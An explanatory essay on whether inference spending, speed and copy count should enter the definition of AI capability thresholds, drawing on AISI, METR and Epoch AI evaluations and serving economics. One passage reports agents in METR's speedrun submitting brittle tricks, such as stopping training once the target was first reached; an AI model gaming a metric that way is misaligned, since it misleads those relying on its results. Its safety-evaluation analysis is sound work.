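# Inference Cost, Speed and Number of Copies in the Definition of AI Capability Levels

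## What a capability level is and what it takes to run a model

A capability level is a named grade of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. People who study the dangers of advanced AI use such levels to mark the point at which a particular harm becomes possible. The level might be defined by the ability to coach a novice through making a biological weapon, or to do the work of an AI company's research staff. A threat model explains how that ability would lead to the harm. Published levels often describe the ability without specifying what it costs to use, how long the system takes, or how many copies of the system can work at the same time. Whether those quantities belong in the definition is an open question.

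The levels matter because developers tie duties to them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form of the commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. A level that triggers such a duty is called a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks built around these commitments in 2025. Developers could instead tie duties to the amount of computing used to train a model, or to an estimate of the probability and size of the harm. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), a brief from an industry body, most have chosen capability because training compute is easy to count but indicates little about what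 a model can do, and nobody yet knows how to estimate risk with much confidence. The brief also warns that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after its release.

Karnofsky reserves tripwires, his word for these capabilities, for dangers whose mitigations are hard and slow to build, such as security that can keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. If the level is set too low, a developer builds those mitigations and holds back a useful product unnecessarily, and if it is set too high, the harm occurs before the mitigations are in place. Karnofsky considers more than skill when choosing tripwires. He starts by asking what would follow if a system with a human expert's abilities "could be copied, run at scale, and deployed to many users".

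### Training, weights and copies

Developers build a model once and then run it many times. They build it through *training*, in which software shows the model an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model is called *inference*, as when a chatbot writes an itinerary for someone who asks it to plan a trip.

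A trained model's weights are a file, and whoever holds the file can load it onto many sets of chips. *Train Once, Deploy Many*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do much of the world's AI computing), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. If training takes 30,000 GPUs and each instance takes 30, the same chips can run a thousand copies at once when training ends. A second human expert, by contrast, needs as many years of schooling as the first. Because one training run serves every copy, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on training one person.

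A *copy*, or instance, is one running session of a trained model, with its own task and working text. One set of chips can serve many sessions at once, so there are usually more copies than loaded sets of weights. Copies can also start other copies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, that model can coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, which are further copies that it gives parts of a job. A customer may therefore be paying for a thousand copies on a single project.

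### Tokens, prices and chips

Language models read and write in *tokens*, units of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for the US Congress, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". A model produces text by predicting one token after another, and each prediction takes more computation. Sellers therefore charge by the token, usually quoting a price per million.

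In November 2026, the cheapest of the newest Claude models in Anthropic's *Pricing* was Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple, high-volume jobs. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for shorter prompts. The most expensive was Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40. Some older models cost more, such as Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75. *Pricing* also gives an example of an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, a mid-range model. The model reads 50,000 tokens at $4 per million ($0.20) and writes 15,000 at $20 per million ($0.30). The session charge adds $0.08, for a total of $0.58.

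Two things complicate the idea of "the" price of a model. One is that the same model sells at several speeds. A Fable 5.2 customer who can wait pays $20 per million output tokens instead of $40, and one in a hurry pays $80 for output up to two and a half times as fast. The other is that the number of tokens per task is not fixed. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they write more of it. Getting better results from the same model by spending more in this way is *inference scaling*. It means that a model has no single cost for a given job, only a cost for doing the job at a given quality. (Price and cost also differ. A developer that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity, not the list price.)

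Computing power needs a unit too, because chips differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specification-sheet figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

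### Two systems, one job

Suppose two AI systems can do the same research job equally well, and the job would take a skilled person a month. One system takes three weeks and costs $100,000, while the other takes an hour and costs $10. Are they at the same capability level?

The numbers are invented. The expensive system's bill is 10,000 times the cheap one's, mostly because it runs for longer. It runs continuously for three weeks, or 504 hours, at about $198 an hour, while the cheap system runs for one hour at $10. The hourly costs therefore differ by a factor of about 20, and the running times by a factor of 504.

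Two systems can reach the same result at very different costs because developers can trade computing in training against computing at inference. Epoch AI estimates that ten times as much computing in training lets a model match its earlier performance with very roughly a tenth of the computing at inference, though the estimate is uncertain and the trade works only across a few powers of ten.

Whether the systems are level with each other depends on the kind of definition. The names that follow are working labels, not established terms. A *single-copy definition* counts only what one copy can do, whatever it costs. A *cost-limited definition* counts what one copy can do within a stated spending limit, meaning the most tokens, computing time or money it may use on the task. A *fleet definition* also requires that a stated number of copies, at a stated speed, be affordable to a stated actor.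 With some made-up limits filled in, they sort the two systems like this:

| Definition | A possible level for the month-long job | The $100,000 system | The $10 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-copy | One copy can complete the job | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Cost-limited | One copy can complete the job for $1,000 or less | Falls short | Reaches it |
| Fleet | A company with $10 million a month can run 1,000 copies at once, each completing the job within a day | Falls short | Reaches it |

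For the fleet row, keeping 1,000 copies of the $10 system busy around the clock for a 30-day month costs $7.2 million, which the company can pay. The same number of copies of the $100,000 system would cost about $143 million, and each would take three weeks to finish a job for which the level allows one day.

Whether a system passes depends on the limits chosen. With a spending limit of $200,000, both systems pass the cost-limited test. If the buyer is a student with $500 instead of the company, neither system reaches the fleet level, although the student can still buy fifty finished projects from the cheap one. The company may also have enough money but be unable to find the chips to run 1,000 copies.

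The definitions therefore differ in what a level describes. Under a single-copy definition, it describes the model and the software around it, and stays the same as long as nobody alters them. Under a cost-limited definition, it describes a model at a given price, so a large enough price cut would bring the $100,000 system over the threshold without any change to its weights. A fleet level also depends on the buyer and the supply of chips.

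Existing definitions of "capability" don't settle which of these is right. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". Cost isn't part of that account, so the $100,000 system qualifies. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", which could well include a budget. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists scalability among a system's technical capacities, alongside performance and autonomy, which is closer to the fleet idea.

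### Ability, affordability and deployment

The sentence "AI can now do a researcher's job" might mean that some system is able to do the job, that somebody can afford to have a system do it, or that AI systems are already doing it in laboratories. People easily confuse these readings, but they should be kept separate because any one of the facts can change while the others stay the same. The developer of the $10 system might finish it and never run it, so the ability would exist at a trivial price but no research would get done. A government with an urgent problem might put the $100,000 system to work at once, though few universities would pay for it.

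*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of resources and opportunities. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the resources and opportunities it has. A trained system in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it lacks the contextual capability until somebody loads the weights and runs them. *Reachable capabilities* fall between the two and include whatever the system could do after obtaining further resources for itself. For example, a model that can't add six-digit numbers may still be able to find a calculator online and use it.

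These resources and opportunities are called *affordances*. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) borrows the term and gives the example of a model that may know how to correspond by email but can't do so until someone connects it to a mail server. Money for computing also seems to be an affordance, since it is a resource in the system's surroundings and the model can't use its abilities without it. But Sharkey and colleagues, who separate ability from deployment quite carefully, don't explicitly include it among the factors that determine a system's affordances. They list how widely the system is distributed, its tools and interfaces, whether it trains online or offline, and its guardrails.

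Deployment can also be hard to observe, since developers use models inside their own companies as well as selling access to them. A fleet definition doesn't depend on observing it, because the level in the table requires that a company *could* pay for 1,000 copies, whether or not any are running. Karnofsky similarly treats deployment as a supposition. He counts a capability as a tripwire if a model that had it would endanger society once widely deployed without precautions, which a developer can try to find out before releasing the model.

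## Ability measured at a stated spending limit

The share of tasks that one copy of a model solves depends on how much it may use on each task. A copy that solves half of a set of tasks might solve two-thirds with ten times as many tokens, and only a quarter with a tenth as many. Its ability is therefore a curve, p(c), the share of tasks it completes when it may use up to c on each, where c is an amount of tokens, computing time or money. A single score is one point on this curve and is incomplete unless the evaluator also reports c.

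The choice of limit wouldn't matter if p(c) rose quickly and then stayed flat, because any generous limit would give the same score. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, accepts a plain score in that case but not where extra spending keeps improving results. The curves of two models can also cross. Suppose Model A solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and gains 5 percentage points whenever the limit grows tenfold, while Model B starts at 20% and gains 20 points. At $100 per task, Model B leads by 60% to 50%.

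| Spending limit per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 45% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 80% |

Model A leads when spending is below about $22 a task, and Model B leads above that. If a capability level requires a model to solve half the tasks, neither model reaches it at $10 a task, only B reaches it at $50, and both reach it at $100. An evaluator who tested only at $10 would correctly report that both models fell short and that A did better, but this result would be a poor guide to what B could do for a customer with $1,000 to spend on each task.

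### How spending more raises the score

The simplest form of inference scaling is longer reasoning, which lets the model check its steps and drop approaches that fail. An *agent* is a model connected to software, called a *harness*, that lets it act through tools over many steps. An agent can use even more tokens productively, for example by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the fault. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long runs the harness has to replace older work with a summary.

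Another way to spend more on a task is to attempt it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give 99.4%. Scores on a whole set of tasks rise more slowly, because q varies from task to task and is close to zero for some.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the right answer. For code or formal proofs, a program can check each candidate. Otherwise, the harness might take a majority vote or ask another model to choose. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which METR quotes, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts increased ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic checker, voting and model-based selection stopped improving after several hundred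 attempts.

The same money can go on one long attempt or many short ones, and the better choice depends on the work. On competitive programming problems, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that several independent attempts solved more problems than one long agent run at every fixed budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) split a fixed number of tokens into ten attempts. This raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. So p(c) also depends on how the harness spends c.

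### What a logarithmic cost axis hides

Developers usually plot these curves with cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. Model B's curve is a straight line on such a chart, even though going from 20% to 40% adds $9 to the cost of each task and going from 60% to 80% adds $900.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that many readers overlooked the effect of spending when OpenAI introduced its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, the most expensive version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would do the same task for $3. That version used over a thousand times as much computing as the cheapest version of o1. The chart of the results didn't show o1 and o3 at the same cost, so readers couldn't tell how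 much of the gain came from a better model and how much from higher spending. Ord thought o3 was probably better at the same cost, but considered the chart weak evidence for this.

The logarithmic axis is useful because on a linear axis running to $1,000, everything below $10 would be crowded against the left edge. But readers have to look at the prices as well as the slope.

### Larger tasks and larger bills

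A model can cost more to run because it is doing larger tasks or because more is spent on the same task. Ryan Greenblatt separates these causes in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour job and a model does it for $10. If the model then does a ten-hour job for $100, its cost has risen tenfold but is still a tenth of the human price. If $100 is instead spent running the model on the original job to improve its chance of success, it costs as much as the person. Greenblatt would call only the second case inference scaling. The gains from inference scaling run out as the model's cost approaches the human price, whereas a model can keep moving to larger tasks at a tenth of the human price.

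Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from AI systems completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with some exceptions, such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post illustrate the idea with invented data, so they can't show whether it is correct.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published data on how token use varies with task length. *More compute, more capability* plots the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks against the time a skilled person would take. Even these minimums rise roughly in proportion to the human time, which suggests that much of the token use reflects the size of the work. The proportion is loose, because AISI's rounded figures of thousands of tokens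 for a minute-long task, millions for an hour and billions for a week grow faster than human time does. Epoch AI makes a similar argument in a reply to Ord, saying that harder tasks often need more steps, so even a model with the training to do them has to use tokens on those steps every time.

A flat spending limit is harder to meet on long jobs than on short ones. Ten dollars may be more than enough for an hour's work but far too little for a month's. Setting the limit at a fraction of what a person would charge for the job, such as a tenth, avoids this problem, but the capability level then changes whenever wages do.

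### Evidence from larger token limits

Until late 2025, evaluators of hacking ability had some reason to use small limits, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and extra tokens mostly led to more failure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limits. AISI and Irregular, a security company, re-ran private tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, again giving a straight line on a logarithmic axis. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to pin down the true success rates, and that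 it couldn't cleanly separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then ran a broader test on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had the same harness and five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions. The five benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and the team added existing AISI data on cyber tasks. The table compares each benchmark's usual limit (the top of the range where there is one) with the raised limit. The last column divides each published gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two limits.

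| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

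TerminalBench's curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's per tenfold increase in the limit, but its limit rose by only about a third, so its total gain looks negligible. HealthBench's curve is flat, as using over 600 times as many tokens raised its score by only a third of a point. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

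These gains vary a lot between models (the spread on FrontierMath is about as large as the average gain), and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was right. In half the runs, the harness gave feedback on whether each answer was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone who needs one answer and can't check it would therefore have a lower success rate than the curve shows.

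Newer models usually gained more from large limits, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They didn't always use fewer tokens. A fixed small limit may therefore understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones, which is a problem for anyone using it to watch for an approaching threshold.

### Benchmark results with a price attached

Some 2026 benchmarks publish costs beside scores, though often with one point per model instead of a full curve of score against cost. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task, less than a fifth of the cost.

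The last few successes can be very expensive. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of 75 healthcare tasks for $136, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354. Sonnet's successes averaged about $3.60 each, while Opus's five additional successes added about $44 each. The dollar totals exclude computing infrastructure, grading and any attempts the evaluators discarded.

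Token price is a poor guide to the cost of a task. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how agents learn in unfamiliar games. In the same harness, Kimi K3 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost less per game, even though its tokens were more expensive, because it used fewer of them (560,000 on average, against 730,000). Changing the harness could also improve performance while cutting the cost.

Many researchers still do not publish inference costs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi that found well-known papers on agent benchmarks disclosed essentially nothing about inference cost. OpenAI's Noam Brown proposes in his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators publish performance as a function of compute, and that developers update their safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

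### The missing budget in time horizons

A well-known way of expressing AI ability in human terms has the same gap. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. They timed people on a range of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a job that takes a person two hours. (It may finish in ten minutes, or take all day.)

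In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR object that METR's own measure, the time horizon, doesn't fully specify how many tokens, experiments or days the agent may use, or what resources the human gets. Kwa and colleagues, most of whom worked at METR, had tried to deal with this by setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. That works if the agent stops improving while it is still much cheaper than a person, but not if it is still improving when it costs as much as the person's wages.

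AISI's cyber results show how much a spending limit can affect measured ability. AISI uses a stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For frontier models in mid-2026, it estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. The trend among models released over the preceding year is also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a capability level were set at "an eight-hour cyber task" with no token limit stated, these frontier models would fall well short of it at 2.5 million tokens and exceed it at 50 million.

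Evaluators sometimes keep the limit low so that models fail some of the tasks. If models solve nearly every task in a set, evaluators can't calculate a horizon because there is no task length at which the models start to fail. METR's note on measures quotes AISI saying that this happened on its cyber tasks without the 2.5-million-token cap. The cap keeps the test useful for comparing models, but the resulting horizon is not an estimate of the most they can do.

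### METR's expenditure horizon

Cunningham and colleagues propose a measure that compares how much progress people and an agent make for the same amount of money. It applies to problems with a number to improve, such as the running time of a program. The agent typically leads at first, because it finds easy improvements cheaply, and then slows down while the people keep going. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the two have made equal progress, so the agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and people are for larger ones. Formally, it is the largest c for which p_agent(c) ≥ p_human(c), where p(c) is the progress made after spending c dollars.

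METR tried this approach on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of progress made by people, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution from the code and discussion, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the six known cases. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

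Six models then had one long run each, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend around $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days. Training times vary by chance, and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will get some fast times by luck, so the team re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements, which gives them a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at $3,300. Contestants had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun by then, so METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed very little to it. Developers have released stronger models since.

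Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a spending limit that counted only tokens would have missed most of the cost. The accounting also somewhat disadvantages the agents, because the human figure leaves out chips (each interviewed contributor had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records). METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much. The agents' curves rise early and then nearly flatten, so lower costs would shift the early part to the left without increasing the final gain.

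The assumed cost of human progress matters much more. If 1% costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 and that of GPT-5.5 to $160, which reverses their order. If 1% costs people $10,000, the horizons are $14,400 and $9,400. A tenfold change in one uncertain input changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. Writing a dollar figure from this method into a capability level would be unwise, though the method still separates the models that made progress from those that made none.

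METR lists other caveats. The runs measure agents working alone, and a person working with an agent may do much better than either alone. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, since some of the changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as it first reached the target. The starting record included improvements by earlier agents, so some of the easy gains had already been made. The developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun, and haven't said whether they did. The method suits problems with a single score and fairly steady progress, which excludes much of AI research.

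A more basic limitation is that the two curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's do. An agent that beats people at every budget has no crossing point, and so no finite expenditure horizon. METR says that if this became true across the work of a leading AI company, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. The measure would therefore stop working at about the level that matters most in many threat models. A ratio of costs would still work, whether or not the curves meet. If people need $2,500 for a 1% gain and the agent needs $50, the agent is 50 times cheaper.

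### Ability at unlimited spending

Someone who doesn't want to choose a limit could define the level by what a copy can do with unlimited spending. This applies the single-copy definition literally, but it works only if p(c) levels off at an amount of spending that evaluators can reach.

Performance sometimes stops improving as models use more tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the end. Some failures also look like limits of the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future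 of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns to extra tokens across several benchmarks and argues that training still limits what a model can do.

On other tests, nobody has found the plateau. All ten models in the AISI data on narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), Joel Becker and a co-author recall that they and others at METR expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as agents got more attempts. They collected more data, and scores kept rising. A single attempt usually did level off with time, but the agent could see its score as it worked, so a harness could start new attempts and keep the best result.

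Repeated attempts are also a problem for a definition that allows unlimited spending. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − q)^k, approaches 100% as k grows, for any q above zero. A model that solves a checkable problem once in a billion attempts, at $1 each, would need about a billion dollars on average, but with unlimited money it would eventually succeed. So would a program that typed random characters. The definition would put both at the same level as a model that succeeds on its first attempt for $1. In practice, people who say "unlimited" mean a large amount, so they still need to state how much.

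The relevant spending limit depends on who is paying. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an amateur could afford. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued and cost rose in proportion to tokens, the model would succeed 48% of the time at $100 an attempt and 66% at $1,000. Nobody has shown that the trend would continue, but a criminal group could afford those amounts, and a government could afford them easily. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want results at both high and low spending, to show what well-funded actors could achieve and what is open to everyone else.

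Running a model at a high spending limit is harder for an evaluator than for an attacker, who may need only one success. At $1,000 an attempt, testing a single model five times on each of the 71 narrow cyber tasks in the AISI data would cost $355,000. AISI is therefore working on ways to forecast performance at high spending from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest limit beyond which a model stops solving new tasks.

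## The speed of a single copy

A limit on what a copy may spend on a task does not set how long the task takes. Developers usually advertise *token speed*, the number of tokens one copy writes per second. *Task speed* is how quickly one copy finishes a whole task compared with a skilled human. *Throughput* is the total number of tokens per second that a set of chips produces for all the copies it serves. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

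Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to do a job, spending 550 minutes reading, thinking and writing and 50 minutes waiting for tests to run. A model that reads, reasons and writes 50 times as fast needs 11 minutes for the first part, but the tests still take 50, so it finishes in 61 minutes. If the result is wrong and the model has to do everything again, the job takes 122 minutes, only about five times as fast as the programmer.

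Doubling its token speed would save only 11 of those 122 minutes, and a model that wrote instantly would still need 100. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the human's time and the model can't shorten it, the model can't be more than 1/w times as fast as the human, however fast it writes. This is Amdahl's law. Getting the job right the first time would save 61 minutes, far more than any increase in token speed could.

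A model can also finish a task sooner by writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results from fewer output tokens, which would shorten a task even at the same token speed. Inference scaling usually makes a task take longer, since ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as long unless the extra tokens go into separate attempts run in parallel.

### Why faster tokens cost more

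*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what limits token speed and what each token costs. Its main examples are older language models running on Nvidia H100 chips, which Erdil assumes rent for $2 an hour. Newer hardware changes the numerical results more than the mechanisms the paper describes.

To write one token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Four H100s, each reading 3.3 terabytes a second, need 10.6 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic for one copy's token takes only about 0.035 milliseconds, so chips serving a single copy would spend nearly all their time reading the weights.

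Providers therefore use *batching*, in which the chips read each weight once and apply it to the next token of many copies. In this simple account, enlarging the batch lowers the cost per token without slowing any copy, until the batch reaches about 300 copies. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so adding copies slows each one down and no longer lowers the cost per token.

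Long tasks complicate this, because the chips must also read stored data about each copy's earlier text, which the copies can't share. Erdil calculates that for another model, Mistral Large 2, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of this data per copy for every new token when the earlier text is 100,000 tokens long. The model's weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with about seven or more copies, reading the stored data takes longer than reading the weights. Savings from batching are also smaller in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of medical models in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose sixfold, from 8 to 48.

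A provider can make each copy faster by splitting the weights across more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller part. The chips then have to combine their partial results four times in each of Llama's 80 layers, or 320 times per token, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. In the simpler version of Erdil's model, the time per token on G chips is

t = (42.4 ms ÷ G) + 320 × 0.002 ms × (√G − 1)

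as long as the batch stays below about 300. The first term is the time spent reading weights and the second is the time spent exchanging results.

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second, each copy | Cost per token (4 chips = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 167 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 14 |

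The last column assumes the same batch size throughout. Going from 4 chips to 9 nearly doubles the speed and raises the cost per token by 20%. Going from 9 to 26 increases the speed by another 40% but doubles the cost per token. Beyond 26, adding chips makes each copy slower.

This version leaves out the time it takes to move data between chips, which grows with the batch. In Erdil's full model, which includes it, a provider that wants the highest speed has to shrink the batch as well. With weights compressed to one byte each, one efficient arrangement for Llama 3 70B has 7 chips serving 136 copies at 107 tokens per second each, for $0.27 per million tokens. The fastest arrangement uses 24 chips to serve a single copy at 189 tokens per second. At $48 an hour, this costs about $70 per million tokens, roughly 260 times as much for 1.8 times the speed. Total throughput falls from about 14,600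 tokens per second to 189. No provider would go quite that far, since adding a second copy would halve the cost per token and barely slow the first.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates the trade-off for a much larger model on hypothetical 2027 chips. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast in the second case, but total throughput would fall by a factor of about 15. The estimate doesn't fully account for delays between chips, so the figures for the faster setting may be optimistic. A fleet definition still has to state the speed and the number of copies together, because a company with enough chips to reach either one may not have enough to reach both at once.

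Better engineering can improve speed and cost at the same time. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, without changing the text's quality. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost per token by about 12%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the two new models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors and cost 20% less per token.

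### What developers charge for speed

The premium for a faster mode fell during 2026. In February, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produced tokens at 2.5 times the usual speed. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, calculated that it was six times the normal price. By June, Anthropic charged a third as much for fast mode on the newer Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fast mode* now advertises the same 2.5-fold gain on Opus 5.5 at twice the standard rate. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better engineering and how much from lower profit margins.

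| Model and mode | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of standard price | Advertised speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast (February 2026) | $150 | 6 | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast (promotional price) | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $300 | 6 | up to 8 times |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from OpenAI's *Fast mode*, and the GPT-6 Astra price comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a batch mode for customers who can wait, at half the standard price of $50 per million output tokens. The price of GPT-6 Astra therefore ranges from $25 to $300, depending on how soon the customer wants the output. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a cheaper Ultrafast mode, at $120, but OpenAI will double that price in March 2027.

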